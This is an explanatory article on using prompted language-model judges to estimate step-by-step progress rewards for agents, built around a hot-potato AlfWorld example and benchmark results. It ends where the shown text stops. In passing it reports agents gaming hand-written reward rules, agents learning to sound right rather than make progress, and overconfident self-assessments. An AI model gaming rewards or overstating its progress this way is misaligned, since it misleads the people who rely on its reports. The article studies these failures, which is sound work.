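# Using a language model's own reasoning to estimate an agent's reward without training, and why the estimates are noisy

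## What is a reward estimate, and why get one without training?

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by letting a language model choose its actions. The model receives a goal in words, picks an action, gets back an observation (a line of text, a web page, a screenshot) and picks the next action, until it finishes or runs out of steps. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the goal and every action and observation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves an agent by trial and error, the environment also returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. A reward estimate is a substitute for the missing rewards at earlier steps. One way to get it is to ask an existing language model, without changing its parameters, how close the agent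 is to its goal.

### A potato in a kitchen

In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,454 trajectories from five text environments to test how well different methods estimate rewards. One environment, AlfWorld, simulates household chores in text, and one of its tasks is "put a hot potato in diningtable". The collection includes two attempts at this task, one by an expert and one by a program that picks actions at random. Each step has a label used as the correct reward.

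| Step | Expert's action | Label | Random action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 3 (a potato is there) | 0.17 | go to stoveburner 1 | 0 |
| 2 | take potato 1 | 0.33 | go to cabinet 7 | 0 |
| 3 | go to microwave 1 | 0.50 | go to drawer 6 | 0 |
| 4 | heat potato 1 | 0.67 | open drawer 6 | 0 |
| 5 | go to diningtable 1 | 0.83 | go to cabinet 8 | 0 |
| 6 | move potato 1 to the table | 1.00 | open cabinet 8 | 0 |
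| 7 | go to toaster 1 | 1.00 | go to toaster 1 | 0 |

The expert needs six steps, and Shen and colleagues label each with the fraction of the route completed, starting with one sixth, then two sixths. They then add an unnecessary walk to the toaster, which keeps the label 1.00 because the task is still done. The random attempt also ends at the toaster, with the same observation that nothing is on it, but its label there is 0. A method needs the history to distinguish these two cases because their latest steps are the same.

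This kind of number is called a progress score, and it usually runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A reward estimate can be the score itself or the change in it from one step to the next. If it is the change, taking the potato earns one sixth and walking to the toaster earns nothing.

### Why one reward at the end is not enough

AlfWorld's reward for the expert's attempt is 0 until the potato is on the table, and then 1. This kind of reward is called sparse, while a dense reward gives an informative value at every step. Sparse rewards make it hard to tell which decisions led to success, which is an old problem. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens with a question Marvin Minsky asked in 1961: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

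The number of actions in a single attempt has grown since then. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the credit assignment problem, reports that a typical AlfWorld attempt takes 5 to 20 turns, an attempt to repair real software takes 20 to more than 100, and an attempt to operate a desktop computer takes 50 to 100. If a long attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, a single final reward penalises the dozens of sound actions after it just as heavily.

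The arithmetic of a common training method makes the loss plain. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the outcomes. If attempt *i* ends with reward Rᵢ, every step in it receives the same credit:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

When every attempt fails, every Rᵢ equals the mean, the numerator is zero, and the agent learns nothing about the task. This happens often with a weak agent. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with eight attempts per task. In the first round, all eight failed on 9 of 16 AlfWorld tasks and on 14 of 16 tasks in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Some of the failed attempts had still found and picked up the right object.

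Scoring only the final result also hides partial progress when people just want to measure an agent. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into subgoals, about nine per task on average, each of which depends on the ones before. A check of the finished files gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth.

Dense rewards help in two ways, the first of which is search. In beam search, an agent tries several actions at each point, scores the results and continues only from the best few, so it needs scores for unfinished attempts. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) ran beam search with a Qwen2.5-3B agent that kept eight branches and tried eight actions from each. The agent reached 76.0 on WebShop with a scorer trained to rate steps, compared with 57.0 with one trained only on final outcomes.

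The second is learning. Fan and colleagues added a separate score for each step to the GRPO credit, and their small agent's success rate on AlfWorld rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. The scores came from Jev 1.13, a general-purpose model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, which they used without further training. Jev's input included the final outcome, an advantage that a scorer doesn't have during a live attempt.

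However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a scorer rewards steps that merely look plausible, an agent in training may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable. A dense reward is therefore useful only if it tracks real progress, which requires a definition of progress.

### Measuring the distance to a goal

Shen and colleagues start from a standard definition, the distance-to-goal reward:

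R(s, g) = 1 − ‖s − φ(g)‖

Here *s* is the true state of the environment, *g* is the goal as someone wrote it, and the double bars stand for a distance. A goal is a sentence and a state is an arrangement of things, so we can't subtract one from the other directly. φ (phi) solves this by translating the sentence into the state that would satisfy it. The reward is 1 when the two states coincide and falls as they move apart. In practice, Shen and colleagues count the goal as reached once the distance is below a small threshold.

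This translation is called goal interpretation. For the potato task, it yields two conditions: a potato is hot, and it is on the dining table. A good interpretation leaves out the steps for meeting these conditions, such as using the microwave. Even this short instruction requires the reader to infer that any potato will do and that "in diningtable" means on the table, and longer instructions require much more inference.

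The other input, *s*, is also a problem because the agent rarely sees all of it. In Zhang's examples, an agent sees a database only through the results of its queries, and a file system only through the commands that list or print files. This is called partial observability. The usual mathematical model of an agent task is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent acts on a history of observations because the state is hidden.

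At step 3 of the potato record, the agent observes only that it has arrived at microwave 1 and that the microwave is closed. The observation doesn't mention the potato, so one has to remember from earlier steps that the agent is holding it and that it is still unheated. A belief state is a running account of what is true, including facts like these. In the classical theory it is a probability distribution over all possible states. For a language model it is usually a few sentences or a list, and it can be wrong.

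A reward estimate therefore replaces both inputs. It uses a belief state in place of *s* and a person's or model's interpretation of the instruction in place of φ(g). An error in either replacement changes the score, even if the comparison between them is perfect.

"Progress" can also be measured in more than one way. Counting conditions would score the expert's attempt 0 for three steps, one half once the potato is hot, and 1 at the end. Shen and colleagues' labels rise evenly because they use the share of the expert's route as a stand-in for distance, so walking to the microwave counts for as much as heating the potato. Both methods are defensible. The random attempt is harder to score. Opening a drawer to look for a potato is reasonable in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it earns 0 here. Zhang makes the general point that an action that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best one available,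 given what the agent knew at the time.

### Rules, trained models and prompted judges

The oldest source of step rewards is a rule that a person writes. For the potato task, the rule might award a third of a point each for picking the potato up, heating it and putting it on the table. Such a rule takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but the person writing it has to know the environment well and write a new one for the next task. Rules also leave things out. When Fan and colleagues replaced their scoring model with a hand-written rule, the agent learned to collect points with actions that did nothing for the task. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a milder case in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, whose standard reward has no term for an extra requirement that the experimenters wanted. A language model given the requirement in plain words could supply the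 missing term. Before training, the model picked the landing on the correct side in 98% of test pairs. But early in training nearly every comparison was between two crashes, and the model's agreement with the true preference over the course of training was only 0.60 to 0.69.

A second approach is to train a reward model on examples. An outcome reward model takes a whole trajectory and predicts whether it succeeded, while a process reward model scores each step. Process reward models were developed in work on mathematics, where a step is either valid or not. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that they are usually trained on solutions in which someone has marked the first wrong step.

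Agent tasks are different. Xi and colleagues point out that an agent can often press "back" after clicking the wrong button, and that it may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. They therefore train their model on the probability that the agent will eventually succeed after taking a given action, and on the change in that probability from the previous step. This probability is closely related to distance to the goal, but it also depends on which agent is acting, because an unreliable agent may drop the potato even when it is one step from the table.

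Training a reward model requires labels, whatever the model is meant to predict. In Wang and colleagues' project, which used human labels to check automatic judges, annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task and more than 5,000 person-hours in total. The automatic alternative is to restart the agent many times from each step and see how often it succeeds. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this works for a mathematical proof but breaks down once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, because those actions can't be undone. Trained models also generalize poorly to new environments. Those that Shen and colleagues trained on one environment made errors 138% larger, on average, in the others.

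The remaining option is to give a language model the goal and the history and prompt it for a score. A model used this way is called a judge, and it may be the same model that runs the agent or a different one. The method is training-free because nobody updates the judge's parameters for the purpose. Zhang remarks that classical reinforcement learning has no real counterpart to this. Its critics, the components that evaluate states, had to be trained from scratch for each environment, whereas a language model already contains relevant knowledge, such as the fact that microwaves heat potatoes.

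Judges are useful mainly because they need no step labels and can score a new task as soon as someone has written it down. Fan and colleagues moved their scorer from household chores to shopping mainly by rewriting one question, though they also had to change how they turned its answers into credit.

Scoring costs are modest. Fan and colleagues paid under $20 per training run for scoring, which took less than 2% of the training time. Wang and colleagues' judges, all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, cost about $10 to $250 to evaluate all 305 desktop tasks, or roughly 3 to 82 cents a task. Both groups sent each finished trajectory in a single request. Scoring after every action means paying for a new call each time, usually with a longer history than the last.

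Inaccuracy is the more serious drawback. The best judge that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 94.3 at recognising that a step had completed a subgoal, close to a human reviewer's 97.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference labels. On whether a step had made progress, which is what a reward estimate has to measure, the judge scored 74.7 and the reviewer 94.1. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, also say that judges save labelling but are potentially noisy and inconsistent across domains. Some of the error is systematic. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges favour fluent and confident accounts, so they tend to pass a failed attempt that the agent has narrated well.

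Shen and colleagues examined the free-form reasoning their judge models wrote before giving a score. Without being told to, the models kept a belief state and worked out the goal's conditions, which improved the scores. The scores were still "discrete and volatile," in the paper's words. They took few distinct values and changed when the agent's real progress had not.

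## How does a prompted model turn a goal and a history into a score?

A program combines the task description, the log of the attempt, and a request for a progress score into one text. The judge reads the text, reasons about it if the request allows, and writes a number. The program extracts the number and uses either it or its change from the previous step as the reward estimate. To score every step, the program calls the judge after each action, with the new action and observation added to the log, so the seven-step potato attempt takes seven calls.

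### Two versions of the request

Shen and colleagues wrote two prompts, one that asks for analysis and one that forbids it. Both address the model as an expert in evaluating task progress and contain the task description, followed by the full text of every action and observation so far, in order. They ask for an integer from 0 to 100 in the format `{"reward": 50}`, so that a program can extract it. Dividing the integer by 100 gives a score between 0 and 1.

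The analytical prompt tells the model to review the history and "evaluate the progress strictly" before scoring. The intuitive prompt tells it to rely on its intuition and answer at once, adding "Do NOT analyze, reason, or explain." Only the intuitive prompt tells the model to score the final state in the history, so a gap in accuracy between the two prompts might not come from reasoning alone.

This switch is meant for general-purpose models that reason when a prompt asks them to. Shen and colleagues' appendix gives Qwen-2.5-14B as the example, although their results table lists Qwen3-14B. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025 that reasons before answering by default, they instead raised the reasoning effort setting from low to medium. The model writes its reasoning in a separate field, which the researchers could read, and its final answer contains only the score.

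The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to 0.01. The model therefore almost always picks the likeliest word, so the same log should nearly always get the same score. The context window, the most text the model can handle at once, was 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each step adds 200 tokens, the window holds about 40 steps, which is enough for most household chores in AlfWorld but not for a long desktop task.

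Neither prompt mentions a belief state, asks for a list of conditions, or defines what a score of 30 or 70 means, so the judge has to supply all of this itself.

### Scoring the potato

The illustrative trace below doesn't come from a real model. It shows what a judge could infer from the expert's log for "put a hot potato in diningtable". The judge starts with the goal's two conditions, that the potato is hot and that it is on the table. After each observation, it updates its estimate of the current state, compares that with the conditions and gives a score.

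| Step | Action | What the judge now knows | Hot? | On the table? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 3 | potato 1 is on the countertop | no | no | 10 |
| 2 | take potato 1 | the agent is holding potato 1 | no | no | 30 |
| 3 | go to microwave 1 | the agent is at the microwave, still holding it | no | no | 40 |
| 4 | heat potato 1 | potato 1 is hot and in the agent's hand | yes | no | 70 |
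| 5 | go to diningtable 1 | the agent is at the table with the hot potato | yes | no | 85 |
| 6 | move potato 1 to the table | the hot potato is on the table | yes | yes | 100 |
| 7 | go to toaster 1 | nothing relevant has changed | yes | yes | 100 |

The log determines most of the entries but not the scores. Neither condition is met in the first three steps, but the score still rises from 10 to 40 because the judge also estimates how much work remains. A judge that only counted satisfied conditions could give a different score even if it identified all the same facts about the kitchen.

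The model can also get facts about the history wrong. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from WebShop, a simulated shopping site. An agent asked directly for its progress treated a product colour as already selected and estimated that the task was 80% complete. When given the same history after seeing example trajectories with progress scores added in hindsight, it described the colour as available but not yet chosen and estimated 45%. The mistaken belief accounted for most or all of the 35-point gap, and the two assessments led to different purchases.

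### Does the written reasoning produce the score?

Shen and colleagues concluded from reading their judges' reasoning that the judges track the state and the goal. The tracking is called implicit because the facts and conditions appear only in free-form text, not in a fixed structure. The paper states the conclusion in one sentence, without reporting how many traces the researchers read or how often the pattern appeared. Their comparison of judges with and without reasoning supports the claim that reasoning as a whole improves the scores, but not the stronger claim that the tracking does.

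A more general problem with reading traces is that a model can settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads up to it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of Shen and colleagues' judge. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer while it was still reasoning. On easy factual questions, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the text could. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. Backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in which answer the model favored, so the text did carry some information about the model's internal state.

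*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the most common pattern, a model kept reasoning after it had committed to an answer. Such a trace can still improve accuracy, so reasoning may be useful to a judge despite the mismatch.

Labels can also sway a judge's verdict and its explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple gave judges pairs of summaries and changed only the labels attached to them. The labels identified each summary's writer as either a language model or an older program. Sometimes the researchers swapped these labels, and sometimes they used an official-looking badge that carried no information. The judges' rankings and explanations shifted with the labels. An agent's confident "task complete" in its log could influence a judge in the same way.

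None of these three studies tested progress scores. A direct test would be to edit the trace, for example by changing "the potato is hot" to "the potato is cold", and let the judge continue from there. If the score didn't change, the judge wasn't using that sentence. Shen and colleagues report no such test, so their traces are good evidence that the models can track the state of the kitchen but weaker evidence that this tracking determines the score.

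### Is reasoning worth the cost?

A direct answer takes a few tokens, while reasoning can take hundreds or thousands at every step. Reasoning lets the judge combine facts from different parts of the log, such as a potato picked up at step 2 and a microwave reached at step 3. It also leaves a record that helps a person find the source of a bad score, though the record may be incomplete.

The benefit of having a judge explain its verdict seems to depend on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their verdicts with judges that answered directly. On easy comparisons, removing the explanation generally made judgments less consistent. On hard ones, it made weaker models such as Qwen3-30B much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

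More reasoning doesn't always help either. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges with access to tools could tell whether agents had completed search, data and office tasks. On a scale where 100 means no errors, GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with its thinking mode on (77.1) and off (77.3). Judging a finished attempt is less demanding than scoring every step, but these results are still a reason to test a judge at several settings before paying for the highest.

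### Rereading the log or carrying notes forward

The procedure so far is stateless. At each step the judge reads the whole log and starts again, with no access to the conditions it listed or the score it gave one step earlier:

score at step t = judge(goal, all actions and observations up to t)

In the stateful alternative, the judge writes down a belief state and passes it to the next call. Each step then has two parts:

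new notes = update(goal, old notes, latest action, latest observation)

score at step t = judge(goal, new notes)

In the potato example, the notes after step 2 might read "the agent is holding potato 1; it is not hot". At step 3, the judge receives these notes and the observation that the agent has arrived at a closed microwave. It adds the new location, keeps the two facts about the potato and scores the result. At step 4, it replaces "not hot" with "hot". The program can have the judge update the notes and score the result in one call or in two.

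Shen and colleagues define both kinds of scoring and describe a stateful version of their judge, which the prompt instructs "to construct and manage belief state over time". However, their results table has no row for it, and the appendix, which describes only judges that receive the full history, includes neither its prompt nor its results. Their finding about discrete and volatile scores is therefore evidence about stateless judges, and it doesn't show whether carrying notes forward would steady the scores. Their own method, StateFactory, carries a state forward, but it computes the score from similarity to the goal instead of prompting a judge for a number.

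The clearest advantage of notes is that the judge processes fewer tokens. If an attempt has 50 steps of 200 tokens each, a stateless judge reads 200 tokens at the first step, 400 at the second and 10,000 at the last, or 255,000 in total. A stateful judge with 300 tokens of notes reads 500 tokens per step, or 25,000 in total, and writes about 15,000 tokens of notes. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. A program stores the full history, but the agent receives only the last five experiments and some summary statistics, so its input at each step stays about the same length as the history grows.

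Notes could also make the scores more consistent. If the judge writes down at the start that "hot" and "on the table" are the two conditions, it is less likely to interpret the goal differently in later calls.

The main danger is that errors in the notes persist. If the judge mistakenly writes at step 3 that the potato is hot, it starts every later call with that error and can no longer see the log that would correct it. A stateless judge can make the same error at step 3 and recover at step 4. Omissions can be just as harmful, because a judge that leaves the contents of a drawer out of its notes can't use them if they matter 20 steps later.

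Giving the judge both the notes and the full log is a compromise, but it makes the quality of the notes harder to assess. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in models that predict how an environment will change. A model that still has access to the history can predict well without using its written state, so accurate predictions don't show that the state is any good. The paper calls this history bypass. The classical remedy is to base the prediction only on the state and the action. For a judge, this would mean scoring from the notes alone, which makes it possible to trace a bad score to a bad note but prevents the judge from checking the log.

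Even when notes are correct, a model may not follow them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) kept the task rules and the model fixed and varied how strongly the record of the task's state constrained the agent. Two open models did not reliably act on a record given as text, whatever the size of the task. Reasoning at every turn fixed this only for a frontier model. The experiment tested how models choose actions, but a judge that overlooks "not hot" in its notes would make the same kind of mistake.

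Developers have tried several forms of notes for agents. *Beyond Memory* (2026) lists running summaries in plain language, chains of states, and audited records of requirements and finished work. *PABU* (2026) records stages of progress and leaves out most facts about objects. Its model keeps one description, such as looking for the potato, until the agent finishes that stage, and then predicts the next. The completed stages form a short history of the attempt. PABU trains its model to do this on successful trajectories, but a prompt could ask for notes in the same form.

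### Scoring yourself or using a separate judge

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the judge was separate from the agent because the trajectories came from experts and random programs. An agent can also score itself. This needs no second model and takes little extra compute, since the log is already in the agent's context. The agent's own reasoning may also explain an odd-looking step when the actions and observations alone don't.

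However, an agent that wrongly believes it has selected a colour will probably score itself as if it had. Self-scores also tend to be too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. The best-calibrated estimates came from a prompt that told the agent to look for bugs in the work, so asking an agent to look for faults may help more than asking for a neutral assessment.

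The score also depends on which question the model is asked. "How much of the task is done now?" is about the current state, while "How much will be done at the end?" requires a forecast that also depends on the agent's skill. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked agents in physical environments both questions, using versions of Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek among other models. As the task went on, the forecasts fell from near complete success towards the actual result, but estimates of current progress became more biased. This bias may grow because the agent has to verify the effect of its latest action and also check whether a growing number of earlier results still hold.

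A separate judge doesn't have to share the agent's mistakes, and a developer can use a stronger model for it than for the agent. But a judge that reads only the log is limited to what the agent observed, so Shi and colleagues also tested judges that could use tools to inspect the environment, for example by opening a file or querying a database. Tools raised the scores of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 13 points each. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored 77.3, slightly above the 75.1 of Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools.

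Shi and colleagues replayed each attempt and let the judge examine the final state. To let the judge do this during an attempt, a developer would need a copy of the environment at every step, or tools that can inspect the environment without changing it.

### During the attempt or after it

A score that guides the agent's next action must be produced during the attempt. If the scores are for training, the judge can wait until the attempt ends and take into account what happened later. Ma and colleagues do both. Their agent estimates its progress before each action, then scores every step again after the attempt, using the full trajectory and the outcome.

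However, a score can mean something different when the judge knows how the episode ended. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a judge the whole trajectory with its final performance score and asks it to label each step GOOD or BAD. If the final score is positive, a step is GOOD when it contributed to the solution. If the final score is zero or negative, a step is GOOD only when it corrected or reduced an error. Suppose one agent picks up a potato, heats it and serves it, while another picks up the same potato but fails the task by serving it cold. Picking up the potato is GOOD for the first agent but can't be GOOD for the second, even though both kitchens were in the same state at that moment. The labels measure a step's contribution to the outcome, not the agent's distance from the goal.

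Later assessments are not clearly better than earlier ones. *EmbodiedMonitor* found that agents judged the final outcome more accurately after the task than before it. They also became more confident, and their confidence still differed from their accuracy by 9% to 35% on average, depending on the model. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, though the differences weren't always significant. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. They suggest an agent reviewing its own work can gain evidence and confidence at the same time.

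### Scores, labels and comparisons

A number from 0 to 100 is one possible answer format. A program can use it to track how far along the agent is and how much a step has added, which is useful for comparing unfinished attempts. But the judge has to pick a precise number when the prompt doesn't define what each number means.

Labels require a less detailed judgment from the model. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses three: +1 for a step that clearly advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, and −1 for an incorrect or counterproductive one. A step can earn +1 by providing information that meaningfully reduces uncertainty, so an agent might get credit for opening a drawer and learning that the potato isn't there. A score based only on the state of the potato would stay the same. Zhai and colleagues chose two labels because they needed only the direction of a step's contribution,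 not its size, and wanted to avoid designing a scoring scheme for each task.

Labels give the same score to steps that contribute different amounts. Heating the potato and walking to the microwave would both get +1, so an agent that made many small helpful moves could collect more total reward than one that solved the task quickly.

A judge can also mark only the important steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to find milestones in a finished trajectory and give a reason for each. The prompt asks for milestones at least three steps apart and tells the model to ignore stretches where the agent was stuck. Marking only milestones avoids small distinctions that the judge may not be able to make, but it leaves most steps without a signal.

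In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two candidates. This suits choosing among an agent's possible next actions during a search, because the judge doesn't have to use a numeric scale consistently. But comparing every pair takes more calls than scoring each candidate, since eight candidates form 28 pairs. A ranking also can't show that all eight are bad, like the early crashes in LunarLander.

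### Turning scores into step rewards

The simplest reward is the judge's score for each step. This works for choosing among candidates at one point in time, but in training it gives the agent an incentive to linger, because the agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. With the illustrative scores above, an expert who finishes at step 6 collects 335 points. An agent that stands beside the table with the hot potato for ten extra steps collects another 850.

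Using the change in score removes this incentive. *ProCredit* (2026) writes the progress score at step t as Φₜ and defines the reward as

rₜ = c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

where c is a positive constant. Waiting now earns nothing, and undoing earlier work costs points. When we add up the rewards for a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel. If R is the environment's reward for the outcome, the total is

S = R + c(Φ_T − Φ₀)

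where Φ₀ is the score at the start and Φ_T the score at the end. An error in the middle therefore doesn't affect the total, but it does give credit to the wrong step. If the judge believes at step 3 that the potato is already hot and gives 70, the walk to the microwave earns 40 points and the heating earns none.

ProCredit also treats exploration more fairly than the step rewards suggest, because it bases a step's credit on the outcome and on all progress from that step onward. Opening an empty drawer has a reward of zero, but if the agent finds the potato on its next move, both moves get the same credit.

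Other methods use variations on the same difference. Ma and colleagues multiply the rise in the retrospective score after each action by a constant. Shen and colleagues subtract a penalty for repeated actions when they use StateFactory to rank an agent's options.

Potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999, treats progress as a potential and rewards the agent for increasing it. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) applies this by having a language model define a progress function for each subtask. It combines these functions into a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the success reward. Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The paper proves that this addition doesn't change the best policy, meaning the best way of choosing actions. The proof requires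 Φ to be a fixed function of the state, so it doesn't apply to a judge that gives the same log different scores on different calls.

The classical technique also sets the potential to zero when an attempt ends. An agent that finishes with the hot potato still in its hand gains 0.7 along the way and loses 0.7 at the end, so its total is the same as if it had never found the potato. *Tev* (2026) drops this property so that failed attempts keep their partial credit. GRPO can then learn from a task even when every attempt fails, because some failures have higher totals than others.

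Tev can do this safely because its progress score reaches 1 only when an automatic check confirms that the task is done. A prompted judge has no such check and may give a failed attempt 100. The outcome reward can limit the effect of such errors. In ProCredit's formula, if R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, scores start at 0 and stay between 0 and 1, and c is less than 1, then a failed attempt totals at most c and a successful one at least 1, whatever scores the judge gives. Without an outcome reward, the formula has no R, so a judge that gives a failed attempt 100 and a successful one 90 ranks the failure first.

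## How accurate are the scores on text-based tasks?

The main evidence is RewardPrediction, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues built from their 2,454 trajectories. Their better judge, gpt-oss-20b, had an average error of 0.322, where 0 means perfect agreement with the labels and about 0.71 means no correlation. This is clearly better than the 0.540 error of a rule that ignores what the agent does and raises the score at every step. It is harder to tell how well the judge follows progress within an attempt, because half the attempts are random and easy to recognise.

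### Five environments, two kinds of attempt

The benchmark consists of pairs like the two potato attempts, one by an expert and one random.

| Environment | Pairs | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (household chores) | 336 | put a CD in the safe |
| ScienceWorld (school science experiments) | 191 | find a living thing and move it to the yellow box |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 300 | buy a gluten-free packaged meal for under $50 |
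| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 250 | get the red block on top of the orange one |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 150 | take the keycard, then the knife, and put the knife on the board |

The expert's labels rise evenly by linear interpolation, so step t of T gets t/T. Shen and colleagues also insert up to three random steps, like the walk to the toaster, before or after the expert's actions so that the length of a log doesn't reveal the label. These extra steps keep whatever reward the environment gives.

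The random attempts are labeled 0 at almost every step. A random program sometimes does something useful by accident, so the researchers discarded any random attempt that matched part of an expert's. This makes the zeros more accurate, but it also removes the failures that look most like successes.

### Measuring the error

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the error measure, EPIC distance, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They wanted to compare two reward functions without the expense of training an agent on each. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because two reward functions can contain different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best, and neither does adding a potential-based shaping term. EPIC first removes differences due to shaping and then calculates

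D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1. D is therefore 0 when the two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.707 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when one rises exactly as the other falls.

Progress scores depend only on the state the agent has reached. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) showed that for such rewards the first stage only subtracts a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so Shen and colleagues could calculate D directly from the scores and labels.

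Distances are easier to interpret when converted to correlations, using ρ = 1 − 2D². The judge's distance of 0.322 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79, and the step-counting rule's 0.540 to about 0.42. StateFactory, Shen and colleagues' own method, has a distance of 0.297, which corresponds to about 0.82.

These conversions are approximate because the published distances are averages, and they tend to overstate the average correlation. For example, if a judge has a distance of 0 on one task and 0.644 on another, the average distance is 0.322, which converts to a correlation of 0.79. But the correlations for the two tasks are 1 and 0.17, which average only 0.59.

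EPIC distance also ignores the scale of the scores. A judge that gave half the correct score at every step would have a distance of 0, even though it gave a finished task only 50 out of 100. A program that picks the highest-scoring action would still make the same choices with this judge, but one that stops the agent when the score passes 95 would never stop it.

### Results by environment

The table gives the EPIC distances that Shen and colleagues published. Lower distances are better. The "trained elsewhere" row, calculated from their results, shows the average distance in each environment for the four models trained on one of the other environments.

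| Method | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting steps | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
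| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| Trained on the same environment | 0.212 | 0.305 | 0.242 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.287 |
| Trained elsewhere | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.564 | 0.600 |
| Trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| VLWM-critic | 0.823 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.896 | 0.738 |

At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b was far more accurate in TextWorld than in any other environment. Its distance there corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97, compared with 0.69 in ScienceWorld, its worst environment. The overall mean weights every environment equally, although TextWorld supplies only 12% of the attempts. The model's average distance rises to 0.341 when weighted by number of attempts, and to 0.374 when TextWorld is left out.

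Shen and colleagues write that judges do slightly better in structured environments, such as TextWorld and BlocksWorld, and that the judges' tracking breaks down in open-ended ones. Only the TextWorld result clearly fits this description. The other four distances for gpt-oss-20b are within 0.03 of each other, and BlocksWorld was the worst environment for Qwen3-14B with reasoning.

### How much reasoning helped

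Asking Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, to reason before scoring cut its average distance from 0.424 to 0.349. The distance fell most in ScienceWorld (by 0.171) and TextWorld (by 0.105), and by 0.025 to 0.047 in the other three environments. Without reasoning, the model did worse in ScienceWorld than the rule that counts steps.

Raising the effort setting of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium barely changed the average, which went from 0.324 to 0.322. This doesn't contradict the Qwen result, because gpt-oss-20b already reasons at low effort, so the comparison shows only that longer reasoning added little on these tasks. The evidence that reasoning improves the scores therefore comes from a single model with 14 billion parameters, and from two prompts that also differed in other ways.

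gpt-oss-20b's overall lead in accuracy comes almost entirely from BlocksWorld and TextWorld. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate than gpt-oss-20b in ScienceWorld and WebShop.

### Comparison with trained models

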